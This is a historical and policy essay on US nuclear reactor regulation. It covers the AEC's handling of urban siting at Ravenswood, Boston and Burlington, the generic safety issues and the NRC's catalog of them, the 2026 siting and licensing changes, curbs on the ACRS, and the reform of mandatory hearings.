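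The staff examined the containment first because if it failed, the rest of the design would not matter. In August 1963 they asked Con Edison how it would measure leaks, monitor the places where pipes and cables passed through the walls, and filter the air. They also ran computer studies of an accident, which indicated that the plant would exceed the dose limits even if every safeguard worked as planned. In a draft report to the Committee, the staff wrote that guaranteeing "essentially zero release" appeared to be an overwhelming problem.

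The Committee's members agreed at first not to reject the site simply for being close to a city, and to judge the safeguards on their merits. In September the head of its Ravenswood subcommittee, Franklin Gifford, called the site "lousy" because it relied too much on equipment. When William Ergen, another member, suggested that the company look elsewhere, its officials cited the cost of transmission lines. The subcommittee came to think that radioactive material could bypass the double containment along many paths. In November one member urged telling the company soon if the answer was going to be no, to save it time and money.

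Con Edison was still offering more safeguards in December, but it withdrew the application in early January 1964, so the Committee never had to write a letter. The company said it could buy hydroelectric power from Canada for five to six mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, compared with six and a half to seven for power from Ravenswood. The Canadian price covered delivery only to the edge of the company's territory. It left out the cost of new lines into the city, and avoiding that cost had been the main reason for building in Queens. A member of the Committee noticed the contradiction at its January meeting.

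Con Edison insisted that public opposition had nothing to do with its decision. Walker thinks the doubts of the staff and the Committee played a major and perhaps decisive part, and the timing fits. The protests may also have mattered, though in the records Walker cites, the company was under more immediate pressure from the staff. Because the AEC had made no decision, the next utility could not learn from this case what the AEC would accept.

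### Boston, Burlington and an unwritten limit

A year later Boston Edison asked the AEC about its Edgar site in Weymouth, nine miles from the center of Boston. Harold Price, who directed the AEC's regulatory staff, wanted to settle the matter with a policy. In February 1965 his staff gave the commissioners a draft statement that excluded reactors from large cities for the time being. The staff argued that nobody had enough experience with the new safeguards, and that a small accident, which was more likely than a large one, would be much harder to handle in a city. They thought gaining that experience would take about ten years, but Commissioner James Ramey thought four or five might be enough.

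The commissioners refused to adopt the statement, and the Committee sided with them. The Committee proposed that metropolitan reactors should closely copy plants that had already run well, but it opposed a ban. The AEC's reactor development division warned that a ban would hurt the public image of reactor safety. The timing was also awkward, because Congress was about to consider renewing the government's accident insurance for reactors. Calling reactors safe enough for cities would make it hard to explain why they needed the insurance, but a ban would suggest that they were not demonstrably safe anywhere.

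The staff went on enforcing their own view in meetings. In January 1966 Richard Doan, the head of reactor licensing, told Boston Edison that he saw no significant safety advance in its design and that the staff would not approve the Edgar site until safeguards had a longer record. He added that nobody at the agency wanted to say officially that large reactors could not go in cities. The company moved its plant to Plymouth.

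Con Edison, meanwhile, had applied to build a second reactor at Indian Point. The Committee was beginning to doubt that a containment would survive every accident, and it pressed for better emergency cooling. The AEC approved the plant in 1966 with additional safeguards. Because Indian Point was the most crowded site the staff had been willing to accept, they privately agreed to oppose any large reactor at a more populous one.

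In December 1966 Public Service Electric and Gas, a New Jersey utility, announced plans for a reactor at Burlington, 17 miles from Philadelphia. The staff called the location poor, and the Committee unanimously found it unsuitable. At Price's suggestion, the Committee told the company only that it did not see how it could endorse the existing proposal, so the company could amend its application rather than be refused. In January 1968 the company announced plans for two reactors in a sparsely populated township farther south.

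| Site | Planned output (megawatts of electricity) | People nearby | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravenswood | 1,000 | 3 million within five miles at night | Withdrawn, 1964 |
| Edgar, near Boston | 600 | 250,000 within five miles, 1 million within ten | Company moved to Plymouth |
| Indian Point 2 | 873 | 38,730 within four miles, 155,510 within ten | Approved |
| Burlington | 993 | Measurably denser than Indian Point | Company moved south |
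| Zion, north of Chicago | Two of 1,040 | 38,855 within four miles, 200,000 within ten | Approved |

The Zion case shows that the limit was loose in practice. The staff accepted the site largely because it resembled Indian Point, although it had about 29 percent more people within ten miles than Indian Point did. Part of that difference may come from comparing a 1965 estimate with a 1960 count. The staff required an additional filter system, and the Committee obtained further research because the Zion reactors were larger. Zion then joined Indian Point as a standard for judging later sites.

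### Was this prudence or evasion?

The staff's caution looks better in hindsight. Con Edison had asked the AEC to rely on the containment holding after a complete meltdown, an assumption the AEC's experts abandoned in 1967. If the AEC had approved Ravenswood in 1963, the safety of several million people would have depended on that assumption.

The AEC also had legitimate reasons not to write a population limit into a rule. Power, weather, leak rate and the layout of the surrounding towns all affect the danger, and a fixed limit could have excluded a good design or admitted a bad one. The policy was also not entirely secret. In March 1966 Clifford Beck, Price's deputy, told a meeting of the American Nuclear Society that the AEC was unlikely to allow a large reactor in an urban center soon.

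The commissioners stayed silent because they and the reactor development division worried about discouraging the industry, and technical uncertainty had little to do with it. In 1965 the Committee sent the commissioners a working paper instead of its usual public letter, to keep the question internal for a while. Eight years earlier, Congress had made the Committee's reports public because the AEC had hidden one. The law covered formal applications, and if a company gave up a site before applying, or before the review ended, there was no report to publish.

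The Committee kept its minutes on crowded sites internal until someone requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. It released them with few deletions in August 1974, according to its letter *ACRS Documents Relating to Siting Evaluation* (1974). Until then, people who lived near Indian Point and Zion could not have known that the staff regarded their towns as the most populous acceptable setting for a large reactor. The AEC had said in *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962) that it was publishing its criteria so that industry, local officials and the public would know how it judged sites, but the criteria did not include the actual population limit.

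The silence hurt companies too. In 1968 Con Edison suggested an underground reactor on an island in the East River, a few hundred feet from Ravenswood, and in 1970 it proposed reactors on artificial islands off Coney Island and Staten Island. Walker told the New York Times that neither had a chance. The New Jersey utility also tried again, at Newbold Island. According to the Committee's 1969 letter, that site was 11 miles from Philadelphia, closer than Burlington had been.

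The staff made the right decisions, and the commissioners evaded responsibility for them. Price's 1965 draft policy would have given the same protection with stated reasons, and the AEC could have lifted the policy when the evidence improved.

### The siting rules proposed in 2026

The licensing overhaul the NRC (2026) proposed in July also covers siting. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, in Nuclear News, quotes Nieh, the agency's chair, as saying the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism." Many of the reactors companies now want to build are far smaller than Ravenswood, and some hold very little radioactive material.

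The Committee described and assessed the changes on July 24 in a letter titled *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). An applicant would calculate the "unmitigated" dose at the edge of its exclusion area, assuming that a severe external event such as an earthquake had caused widespread failure of the plant's equipment. The calculation could take into account only the natural properties of the radioactive material, such as how readily it escapes when hot. A reactor with a dose below 25 rem would fall into Tier 1, and one with a higher dose into Tier 2. Draft guidance divides sites into five categories that determine how strong an earthquake the plant must withstand and how thoroughly the applicant must study the ground, floods and weather.

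This nearly reverses the 1962 calculation, which assumes the containment stays intact and determines how far away people must be. The new calculation leaves out the safeguards to determine how much a plant depends on them. Ravenswood would have been well inside Tier 2. A very small reactor might stay in Tier 1 even with people living nearby, and Forbes's argument that safety should not depend on location is much stronger for such a plant than it was for Ravenswood.

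The Committee supported the graded approach, which it called "a worthy objective," and found the new methods for geology, flooding and weather reasonable. Its most important criticism was that the draft guidance explains how to treat a loss of cooling but is less clear about a power surge, in which the chain reaction speeds up and the control rods fail to stop it. The Committee warned that in some very small reactors such a surge could do much more harm than a loss of cooling. An applicant that left it out might wrongly place its reactor in Tier 1. The Committee asked the staff to say whether and how applicants must count these events.

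The Committee also worried that a large figure for the unmitigated dose, which describes unrealistic conditions, could alarm people who have heard that small reactors are safe. It asked the staff to choose their words carefully, which is sound advice as long as the figures stay public. Because the staff had written so many changes so quickly, the Committee urged them to check for gaps and contradictions before finishing the rule.

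None of the Committee's comments on siting deals with how many people live around a plant, the question that decided Ravenswood, Edgar and Burlington. The Committee also did some of its preparation in closed sessions with the staff over the preceding six months. The public could comment on the proposal until August 31, and the NRC expected to issue the final rule in December, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

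## How did questions about one reactor become safety issues for all of them?

When Con Edison proposed the Ravenswood reactor, the staff and the Committee doubted whether its containment would do what the company promised. Within five years, doubts about containment applied to every large reactor in the country. A question like this, which affects many reactors and is worked on separately from any one license, is called a generic safety issue. The Committee found many of the early ones because the law required it to read every application.

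### What a reader of every application could see

A company's engineers knew their own plant, and an AEC reviewer knew the part he had to check, but the Committee's members read about one plant after another, nearly all designed by a few manufacturers. In 1964, while reviewing Connecticut Yankee, the Committee asked for a study of an accident in which the pressure inside the reactor shoots out a control rod and the chain reaction suddenly speeds up. This danger was not specific to Connecticut Yankee. According to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023), designers of large reactors then either limited how much any one rod could affect the reaction or added a mechanical restraint.

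When a plant had a weakness that competitors' plants shared, the Committee usually approved the plant and named the problem in its letter. Holding up one company over a shared weakness seemed unfair, and approving the plant without comment would have hidden the problem. As the problems accumulated, the Committee stopped repeating them and used a stock paragraph saying that problems cited in earlier reports should be "dealt with appropriately by the Regulatory Staff and the applicant." This kept the letters short, but someone living near a new plant would have had to read all the Committee's old letters to learn what the problems were.

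On December 18, 1972, the Committee finally sent the AEC's chairman a list of these issues, *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1972). Light-water reactors are the common kind, cooled by ordinary water. The list had 25 resolved items and 22 pending ones. Some of the resolved items were modest, such as requiring seven days' fuel for emergency diesel generators. The pending items included the reliability of emergency cooling and the failure of automatic shutdown.

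The Committee counted an item as resolved once it and the AEC's licensing staff had reached "a specific conclusion or policy decision," even if no one had changed a plant. The letter added that requirements might differ for plants already under construction. Later critics of the NRC objected mainly to this definition of "resolved."

The Committee updated the list every year or two. The list included only problems from the Committee's own letters, and ACRS's *Status of Generic Items Relating to Light-Water Reactors* (1976) noted that the NRC staff's list had others. Even so, the list was a useful invention that took little work, and a committee reviewing a series of AI models could keep one too.

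### The pressure vessel

The reactor vessel is a thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water. Most safety equipment has a backup, but the vessel does not. If it split open, it could not hold the water that emergency pumps supply.

The Committee first raised the problem in 1961. Neutrons from the core strike the steel for decades and make it more brittle. Steel that is warm enough stretches before it breaks, but below a critical temperature it can crack suddenly, and neutron damage raises that temperature. In 1964 a very large heat exchanger made by Foster Wheeler failed during testing close to its critical temperature. Radiation had not damaged it, but the failure was a reminder that big steel vessels can break.

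The next year the Committee reviewed Dresden-2 in Illinois, a much more powerful reactor than any the AEC had approved. Members debated whether to address the reactor vessel through a condition on this plant or as a question for the whole industry. They decided to support the construction permit and write separately to the AEC about all reactor vessels.

That letter, dated November 24, 1965, called a sudden rupture very unlikely. It asked for better stress analysis and inspection to make one even less likely. It also asked the industry to develop ways to limit the harm if a vessel did burst, such as core cooling that would keep working.

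The industry and the AEC acted on the request for prevention. By 1972 the Committee listed the toughness of vessel steel, regular inspections during a plant's life, and the monitoring of neutron damage as resolved issues. Nobody seriously pursued the other request, and American rules still do not require a plant to survive a burst vessel. Regulators consider a burst too improbable to design for, so the safety case depends entirely on the quality of the steel.

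After a pipe break, the emergency system pours cold water into a hot vessel, and the shock could crack brittle steel. The 1972 list left this part of the problem pending until tests on irradiated steel were complete. In March 1978, an electrical fault at Rancho Seco in California cooled the vessel by about 300°F in roughly an hour while the pressure inside was high. This combination is worse than a cold shock alone because the pressure can drive a crack through the wall, but the vessel was new enough to withstand it.

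The NRC made the combination an unresolved safety issue in 1981, listed as A-49 in its *Task Action Plan Items*. A 1985 rule limits how far the steel's critical temperature may rise (270°F for most of the vessel). Beyond that limit, the owner must reduce the neutron damage or justify continued operation. The Committee had first raised neutron damage 24 years earlier.

### Emergency cooling

The emergency cooling issue moved faster. In 1966 the Committee pressed for better systems at Dresden-3 as well as at Indian Point 2. By August General Electric had offered, for Dresden-3, a second way to flood the core and an automatic system to lower the pressure so that the low-pressure pumps could work. Westinghouse soon added accumulators, tanks of water under gas pressure that empty into the reactor without pumps.

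The Committee also wanted to know what would happen if all this equipment failed. The AEC gave the question to a task force led by William Ergen, who had been one of the doubters about Ravenswood. In its October 1967 report, the task force gave up the old assumption that the containment would always hold, but still called a core melt improbable and the emergency cooling designs reliable. In February 1968 the Committee strongly recommended studying ways to protect the public after a large meltdown, but the AEC put most of its effort into preventing one.

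Safety therefore depended on whether emergency cooling worked, and nobody had tried it on a full-size reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested it on a small, electrically heated model. Walker and Wellock write in their history that steam pressure held the water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to show how a real plant would behave, but the results still cast doubt on the computer codes that the industry relied on.

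The AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling in June 1971 and opened a hearing on them in January 1972. Officials hoped that one hearing on the rule would stop opponents from arguing the same point in every licensing case. A coalition of about sixty citizen groups took part, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, and some of the AEC's own experts testified to their doubts. In January 1972 the Committee had told the AEC that emergency cooling needed improvement, and the NRC's *ACRS 1972 Letter Reports* shows that it wrote again about the proposed standards in October. The hearing ended in July 1973, after 125 days of sessions and more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

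The final rule came in December 1973. Applicants had to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F after the worst pipe break, a hundred degrees lower than the interim limit. The tubes' reaction with steam, which gives off heat and hydrogen, could consume no more than 17 percent of their thickness. The rule also required deliberately pessimistic assumptions in the calculations. In tests on a small working reactor in Idaho, starting in 1978, emergency cooling worked better than those calculations predicted, and in 1988 the NRC allowed more realistic calculations.

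The hearing forced the AEC to defend its technical case in public against people who had read it closely. It also kept attention on the largest pipe breaks, whereas the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak.

### Failure to shut down

A reactor trips, or shuts itself down, when something ordinary goes wrong, such as a pump stopping. In January 1969 a consultant to the Committee asked what would happen if the control rods then failed to go in. The reactor would keep producing heat while the plant was losing its normal means of removing it, and in some designs the pressure could damage the cooling system.

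The industry's answer was that shutdown systems had several copies of each part, which were very unlikely to all fail together. But copies can share a defect, such as a faulty batch of relays, so a single cause can disable them all. Failures also become more frequent as the total number of trips grows. If a shutdown system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, a reactor that trips five times a year would have one failure in 2,000 years on average, while a hundred such reactors would have one every 20 years.

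In its reports on Hatch-1 in Georgia and Brunswick in North Carolina, the Committee recommended that each company study how to keep a shared defect from blocking the control rods, and how to make the consequences tolerable if one did. The AEC staff adopted a position in 1973, and manufacturers spent the rest of the decade disputing the need for expensive changes. In June 1980, operators tried to shut down Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama, which was at low power, and 76 of its 185 control rods failed to go in fully. The operators needed several attempts and about a quarter of an hour to insert them.

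The failure the consultant had worried about happened at Salem 1 in New Jersey. On February 25, 1983, the reactor signaled for a shutdown, but both circuit breakers that should have released the control rods stayed closed. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators found that the breakers had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment as the automatic signal. Poor maintenance had left the same mechanism sticking in both breakers.

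That July the NRC sent all plant owners a letter of required actions based on the "generic implications" of Salem. In June 1984, 15 years after the consultant's question, it issued a rule on the wider problem. The rule required each plant to have equipment, separate from its normal shutdown system, that would limit the damage if the control rods stayed out of the core. In one common type of plant, this equipment had to start the backup water supply and stop the turbine automatically.

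The rule was reasonable, and the NRC had published proposals for it before the events at Salem. But the agency had spent years estimating how unlikely the failure was, and the practical argument ended only when two breakers failed there.

### Congress asks for a plan

In October 1976 the NRC's commissioners told their staff to write a program for resolving generic issues, with schedules and staffing. Congress made this a legal duty in December 1977 by adding Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act. The section required the NRC to submit a plan for "unresolved safety issues" by January 1, 1978, less than three weeks later, and to report progress every year. The NRC published its plan that January.

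Unresolved safety issues were a narrower category than generic safety issues. They raised important questions about whether existing requirements were adequate, and they involved conditions the NRC would not accept over a plant's lifetime. There were 27, and the NRC has closed them all.

The agency had trouble ranking everything else. The NRC's *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures* describes four schemes between 1977 and 1979, the last a points system that the staff abandoned as too subjective when Three Mile Island produced a flood of new issues. In 1983 the commissioners approved a formula:

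R = C ÷ (N × F × T × D)

C is the cost of developing the fix and installing it everywhere. N is the number of reactors, T the years they have left, F the yearly reduction in the chance of an accident at each reactor, and D the sum of individual doses to the public from the accident, in person-rem. R is the cost of avoiding one person-rem.

Suppose a fix for 20 reactors with 25 years left to run would lower each one's yearly chance of a core-damaging accident by one in 50,000, and that such an accident would cause a million person-rem. The fix would avoid 10,000 person-rem on average. If it cost $10 million, R would be $1,000, which was below the $2,000 limit for high priority under the thresholds in use from 1995. If it cost $30 million, R would be $3,000 and the priority would be medium.

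The staff gave high priority to any fix that cut the chance of core damage by more than one in 10,000 a year, whatever its cost, and dropped issues whose fixes would cut it by less than one in 10 million. Cost mattered only between those limits. Estimates of D assumed the weather of Moline, Illinois, no evacuation, and 340 people per square mile around every plant. Those assumptions are acceptable for comparing issues that affect many reactors, but they don't account for the larger populations near plants such as Indian Point.

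After an issue received a high ranking, the NRC still had to decide whether to require changes. If it found a change necessary for adequate protection of the public, it ordered the change regardless of cost. Other improvements had to be worth their cost. Owners normally had two refueling shutdowns, and at most three years, to install a fix.

The Committee's role shrank as the staff's program grew. In 1980 Chester Siess, who had signed the Committee's first list as chair, proposed merging the Committee's list into the staff's and having the Committee monitor the staff's progress (Major 1980, *Status of Generic Items*). By 1992 the Committee was commenting on batches of the staff's rankings (for example, Ward 1992, *Proposed Priority Rankings of Generic Issues*).

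### What the catalog contains

The NRC keeps the results in a running catalog, *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* (NUREG-0933), which has had 35 supplements. The NRC's summary table counts 876 issues of all kinds, including questions about licensing and the environment. It lists 423 as resolved, 144 as dropped and 132 as covered by other issues. Only two are active, and three more are waiting for NRC offices to finish the work.

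The totals conceal a large difference between the two biggest groups of safety issues:

| Outcome | From the plan after Three Mile Island | Raised separately |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement or guidance | 66 | 24 |
| Covered by the main set of orders after the accident | 84 | 0 |
| Resolved with no such change | 69 | 66 |
| Dropped | 21 | 108 |
| Merged into another issue | 46 | 54 |
| Unfinished | 0 | 6 |
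| Total | 286 | 258 |

More than half of the issues in the first group led to new requirements for plants, compared with fewer than a tenth in the second. Staff and outsiders could propose an issue on weak grounds, so many deserved to be dropped. Changes are also easier to impose after an accident, because the danger is no longer theoretical. The table can't separate these explanations, but the three histories above suggest that both apply.

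In 1999 the NRC replaced the rankings with a screening process. Since 2015 the process has had three stages: screening, assessment and implementation. It admits few issues, and all of them are supposed to be serious.

### Licensing plants with questions open

The AEC and the NRC licensed dozens of reactors while the vessel, emergency cooling and shutdown questions were unresolved. The most pointed criticism is in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) by the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, which argued that reactors ran for years with known flaws, that the NRC was slow to decide on fixes and slower to see them installed, and that the industry had captured its regulator.

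Its best evidence was that resolved issues had come back. After a pipe break, pumps collect the spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the containment and send it back through the core, but loose insulation can clog the screens in front of the pumps. The 1999 edition reported that this clogging problem had reappeared four times since the NRC declared it resolved. It also counted six plants where steam generator tubes had ruptured after the NRC resolved that issue in 1988. The NRC reopened the sump question, and the Committee was the first to warn that chemical reactions could worsen the clogging and that bigger screens might let more fiber through to the core.

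Plants were still slow to install safety fixes in the 2010s. The NRC accepted the danger of dam failures upstream of nuclear plants as a generic issue in February 2012. Six years later, 13.1 percent of the affected reactors had made the fixes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Dashbored*.

No reactor could have been licensed if every generic issue had to be resolved first. In December 1972 the Committee had 22 items pending, and most applied to whole classes of reactor. Research on one could take a decade and would turn up others. Meanwhile, the Committee and the staff considered the open items plant by plant, and a plant might have a feature that made an issue less urgent there. In 1977 an NRC appeal board tightened this practice in a case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana. It held that the staff must say which open generic issues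 affected a plant and why construction could go ahead anyway.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, weighed both positions in October 1979. It accepted that a company could get a license before solving a generic problem, provided the NRC had a strict procedure for solving such problems on time. But the evidence indicated that the NRC had no such procedure, and that calling a problem generic could be "a convenient way of postponing decision on a difficult question."

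The Kemeny Commission's account of the accident supports this. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned in writing that the same error could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company had still not sent them thirteen months after the warning, when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators turned them down. The Commission also blamed everyone's focus on large pipe breaks, which happen too fast for operators to do much, while small breaks leave operators time to make things worse.

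None of the three issues above caused the accident. But the 1972 list included the need for instruments to follow the course of an accident, and the operators had no gauge showing how much water was in the reactor vessel. The Committee had sent its latest status report on March 21, 1979, a week before the accident.

The Kemeny Commission had the stronger argument. A regulator can license plants with unresolved safety questions if it explains why each plant is safe enough in the meantime and sets a deadline for resolving them. After 1977 the NRC usually gave the explanation, but it postponed its deadlines for years.

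### Can the Committee still raise a generic issue?

The Kemeny Commission wanted to strengthen the Committee by letting it start a rulemaking on any generic issue it found. It also thought the Committee should no longer have to review every application, a change the House voted for in 2026. The NRC partly adopted these proposals in *Participation by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (1981). Under that rule, the Committee can recommend a new regulation, and the commissioners must answer in writing within 90 days, with reasons if they refuse or delay.

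This rule is still in force as of early December 2026, but since Executive Order 14300 the Committee has largely stopped choosing its own subjects. According to the transcript of its July 2026 meeting, it will take up matters beyond new reactors and proposed standards "at the direction of the Commission."

The NRC's November rule would formalize that. In *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, Gayed (2026) says the rule ends generic reviews that the Committee starts without the commissioners' approval and cuts back the 90-day reply, among other powers. Objections are due by December 17, and the rule is now set to take effect on February 1, 2027, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

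So the Committee will be able to raise a general problem when it arises in an application or a proposed standard, as it did with Dresden-2, but it will need permission to look for such problems on its own. Members could argue that this interpretation of their standing duty under the 1957 law is too narrow, and the House bill would support that argument.

The rule also ends the Committee's automatic review of license renewals. Gayed counts 85 renewals still to come. The NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel on each, which is little money for a plant that will run for another 20 years. An aging problem common to many plants, such as a vessel growing brittle, is most likely to show up in renewal applications.

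## What are hearings for when nobody objects, and are they worth holding?

The 1957 law that made the Committee's reports compulsory also required a public hearing on every reactor application, whether or not anyone wanted one. The AEC and then the NRC spent much of the next 69 years working out what to do at uncontested hearings. In June 2026 the NRC turned these hearings into public meetings near the proposed site, and a law that President Trump signed on December 3 appears to have removed the requirement to hold them.

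### Hearings with and without an opponent

A contested hearing starts with an objection. Once the NRC has docketed an application, anyone with a stake in the outcome, such as a family living near the site, can petition to take part. Petitioners must show how the plant could affect them and raise at least one specific objection, called a contention, with some support. A claim that the company has misjudged how high the local river can rise might qualify, but a general fear of radiation would not. A licensing board decides which contentions to admit, takes evidence on them from the objectors, the company and the NRC staff, and rules. A board refused Byron its operating license in 1984 after a contested hearing.

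A mandatory hearing can go ahead even if nobody objects. The company wanted its permit, and by the time of the hearing the staff had usually finished their review and recommended granting it. The presiding officials therefore had to decide what to ask two sides that agreed with each other.

### Why Congress required one, and then required fewer

The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces the 1957 requirement to congressional worries about secrecy at the AEC, which both promoted and regulated reactors. The AEC had just issued the Fermi permit while withholding its own advisers' doubts. Having to present each application in public would make that harder to do again. In a study that year, the Joint Committee's staff had also suggested that people should be able to give their views early without the burdens of a contested case.

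At first the AEC had to hold hearings on operating licenses as well as construction permits, so each reactor needed at least two. Many were formal proceedings in which nobody disagreed. In 1962 Congress kept the compulsory hearing only for construction permits, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*. From then on, the AEC had to offer a hearing on an operating license but had to hold one only if someone with a stake asked.

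That was a sensible place to keep it, because the company can still move the plant at that point. By the operating stage, the neighbors have had years to learn about the project and can object if they wish. But a hearing on request depends on somebody having the time, money and expertise to ask for one. The League of Women Voters of Rockford had enough of all three to fight Byron, but nobody petitioned at Kemmerer.

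The 1962 law also let the AEC appoint licensing boards to conduct its hearings. Until then, a single hearing examiner, usually a lawyer, had presided. The boards' technical members could question an engineer's calculations themselves.

### How the hearing became a check on the staff

Morgan Lewis says the early boards considered a wide range of issues in detail. Many cases lasted years, including those for the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina and two reactors in Washington State. Some companies also prolonged their cases by substantially revising their applications.

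A 1971 court decision added to the boards' work. The AEC had kept environmental questions out of its mandatory hearings. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and a federal appeals court in Washington held that the AEC had to treat environmental issues as it treated safety. The next year the AEC changed its rules to require a board, even if nobody had objected, to judge whether the staff's environmental review was adequate, weigh the project's costs and benefits for itself, and consider the alternatives.

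Utilities then stopped ordering reactors, and the NRC held only a few mandatory hearings in the next 30 years. When applications returned in the 2000s, the agency had to decide how closely the boards should review uncontested applications. Exelon's application for an early site permit at Clinton, Illinois, became the test case. The commissioners ruled in 2005 that the staff had "prime responsibility for technical fact-finding on uncontested matters." A board should check whether the staff had done enough to support their conclusions, without repeating the analysis. This became known as a sufficiency review.

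The NRC simplified the hearing several more times. In 2007 it deleted from its main hearing rule the list of safety and environmental findings that a board had to make, but it overlooked two similar provisions elsewhere in its regulations. In 2010 the commissioners decided to conduct the hearings on combined licenses themselves. In 2024, under Chair Christopher Hanson, the NRC adopted a format with no live session. The staff and the company submit documents, then answer the commissioners' written questions in writing. The NRC used this format for Kemmerer and for Kairos Power's Hermes 2.

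By then the mandatory hearing had lost most of the features people expect of a hearing. Anyone could read the public documents, but the public could not speak or comment.

### What the check cost and what it caught

Kemmerer gives a rough idea of the delay. The staff and the Committee had both finished their reviews by the end of November 2025, but the commissioners did not authorize the permit until March 2026. The hearing stage therefore accounts for nearly all of the review's overrun past the new 18-month limit. Even without a hearing, the commissioners would have needed some of that time if they were to read the file and decide the matter themselves.

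Representative Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, said in July 2026 that uncontested hearings had delayed three advanced-reactor applications and that three more were pending, according to Daily Energy Insider. A delay of a few months matters to a company with engineers and suppliers waiting. But even with a hearing, the Kemmerer permit came ahead of the NRC's own schedule and, according to the website Legis1, 11 percent under budget.

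The NRC has published little about what these hearings cost. In April 2026 it issued a rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), that it said would make the hearings more efficient, but it offered only a qualitative analysis "in absence of reliable data." The NRC had been holding these hearings for two decades and tracks its staff's hours closely enough to bill applicants for them, so it should have been able to estimate the cost.

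The hearings occasionally changed a license. After their hearing on V.C. Summer, the commissioners attached two conditions to its licenses in March 2012. The owners had to inspect and test the emergency cooling valves that are opened by a small explosive charge, and prepare for an extreme natural event that cuts off the plant's power. Both conditions were useful, but the staff could have written them without a hearing, and after the Fukushima accident the NRC was already ordering operating plants to prepare for the loss of power.

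At Kemmerer, the commissioners' written questions led to an understanding about when TerraPower should seek a permit amendment during construction. This clarified the permit's terms but did not change the plant. Neither case had a result as significant as the design change that the Committee's questions prompted at NuScale.

The hearing also put the commissioners' disagreements on the record. In February 2012 they approved the Vogtle licenses by four votes to one. The chair, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that, before the reactors ran, the owner would make the safety improvements prompted by Fukushima. Anyone who later wanted to know whether the NRC had considered the question could read both sides.

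### Duplicate work, or a decision somebody has to sign?

The NRC argues that the sufficiency review repeats work. The staff have already examined the application for a year or more, the Committee has reviewed the hardest parts, and the commissioners hear about significant problems as they arise. The agency concludes in the policy statement that a further formal check is "simply unnecessary." It also argues that the reasons for the 1957 law no longer apply. Congress abolished the AEC and separated its two jobs. The industry has 94 commercial reactors running and decades of experience. People can find applications and safety evaluations online, and later laws on freedom of information and open meetings limit what an agency can hide.

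Three Mile Island Alert's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing* rejects this reasoning. The group, named after the plant where the 1979 accident happened, points out that the new form of hearing takes place before the staff's review exists, needs no commissioner and produces no findings. It calls the claim that the old conflict of interest has ended "fiction," because it believes the NRC clearly promotes nuclear power.

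The group overstates this point. Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not own reactors, supply them with free fuel or run a program to sell them. The agency cites the end of that conflict of interest, but the president has partly brought it back. Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to weigh the benefits of more nuclear power to the economy and national security in licensing decisions, and the agency now describes its work as including "enabling the deployment of nuclear power."

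The critics of the sufficiency review are right on the technical question. A handful of commissioners can't redo a safety evaluation that took dozens of specialists more than a year, and in the Clinton decision the NRC stopped expecting anyone to try. The hearing was valuable mainly because it made the commissioners, whom the president had appointed and the Senate had confirmed, say publicly why the permit should go ahead. The public's other chances to take part let people address the NRC, but none obliges the commissioners to explain their decision. Supporters of nuclear power sometimes argue that these other chances are enough, and Representative Troy Balderson, an Ohio Republican, counted more than 20 in a reactor licensing case.

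The NRC could have kept that part by voting in public and issuing a short written opinion, at least for each first-of-a-kind reactor. This would not require a hearing, months of preparation or a second set of documents.

### The April rule and the June policy

The April 2026 rule deleted the two environmental provisions that the NRC had left in place in 2007. The agency reasoned that the Calvert Cliffs court had required equal treatment of environmental and safety issues, and that because the rules had not required safety findings in a mandatory hearing since 2007, they need not require environmental findings either. This is a fair reading of the decision, although opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant had sued to get more environmental scrutiny, and the NRC achieved equality by removing both requirements.

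The rule also removed language that had barred the commissioners from issuing an early site permit or combined license before a hearing. The NRC called the connection between hearings and issuance a "historical but unnecessary link." The rule took effect on May 15, 2026. The NRC did not invite public comment because the law does not require it for procedural rules.

Nor did it seek formal comments on the policy statement, which took effect on June 8. The commissioners handed the job of holding mandatory hearings to the agency's top staff official, the executive director for operations, who can pass it down to an office director. The process now works like this:

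1. The staff docket a complete application and publish at least 30 days' notice. The same notice can announce the chance to request a contested hearing.
2. About 30 days after docketing, the staff hold a meeting as close to the proposed site as practicable, and normally not on the company's premises. People can attend in person, and the staff may also let them join online.
3. A facilitator from the NRC runs the meeting, with at least one senior manager present.
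4. The staff describe the project, its potential hazards, anything unusual about it and how the review will work. The company can speak for up to 30 minutes. All the presentations together should take no more than an hour.
5. Members of the public ask questions or comment for up to three hours, with five minutes for each turn. The staff answer on the spot where they can.
6. People have two more weeks to send written comments. The staff publish a summary of the meeting with answers to any questions they could not deal with at the time.

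The staff are then supposed to use the comments in their review "as appropriate." Nobody rules on anything, and no commissioner has to attend.
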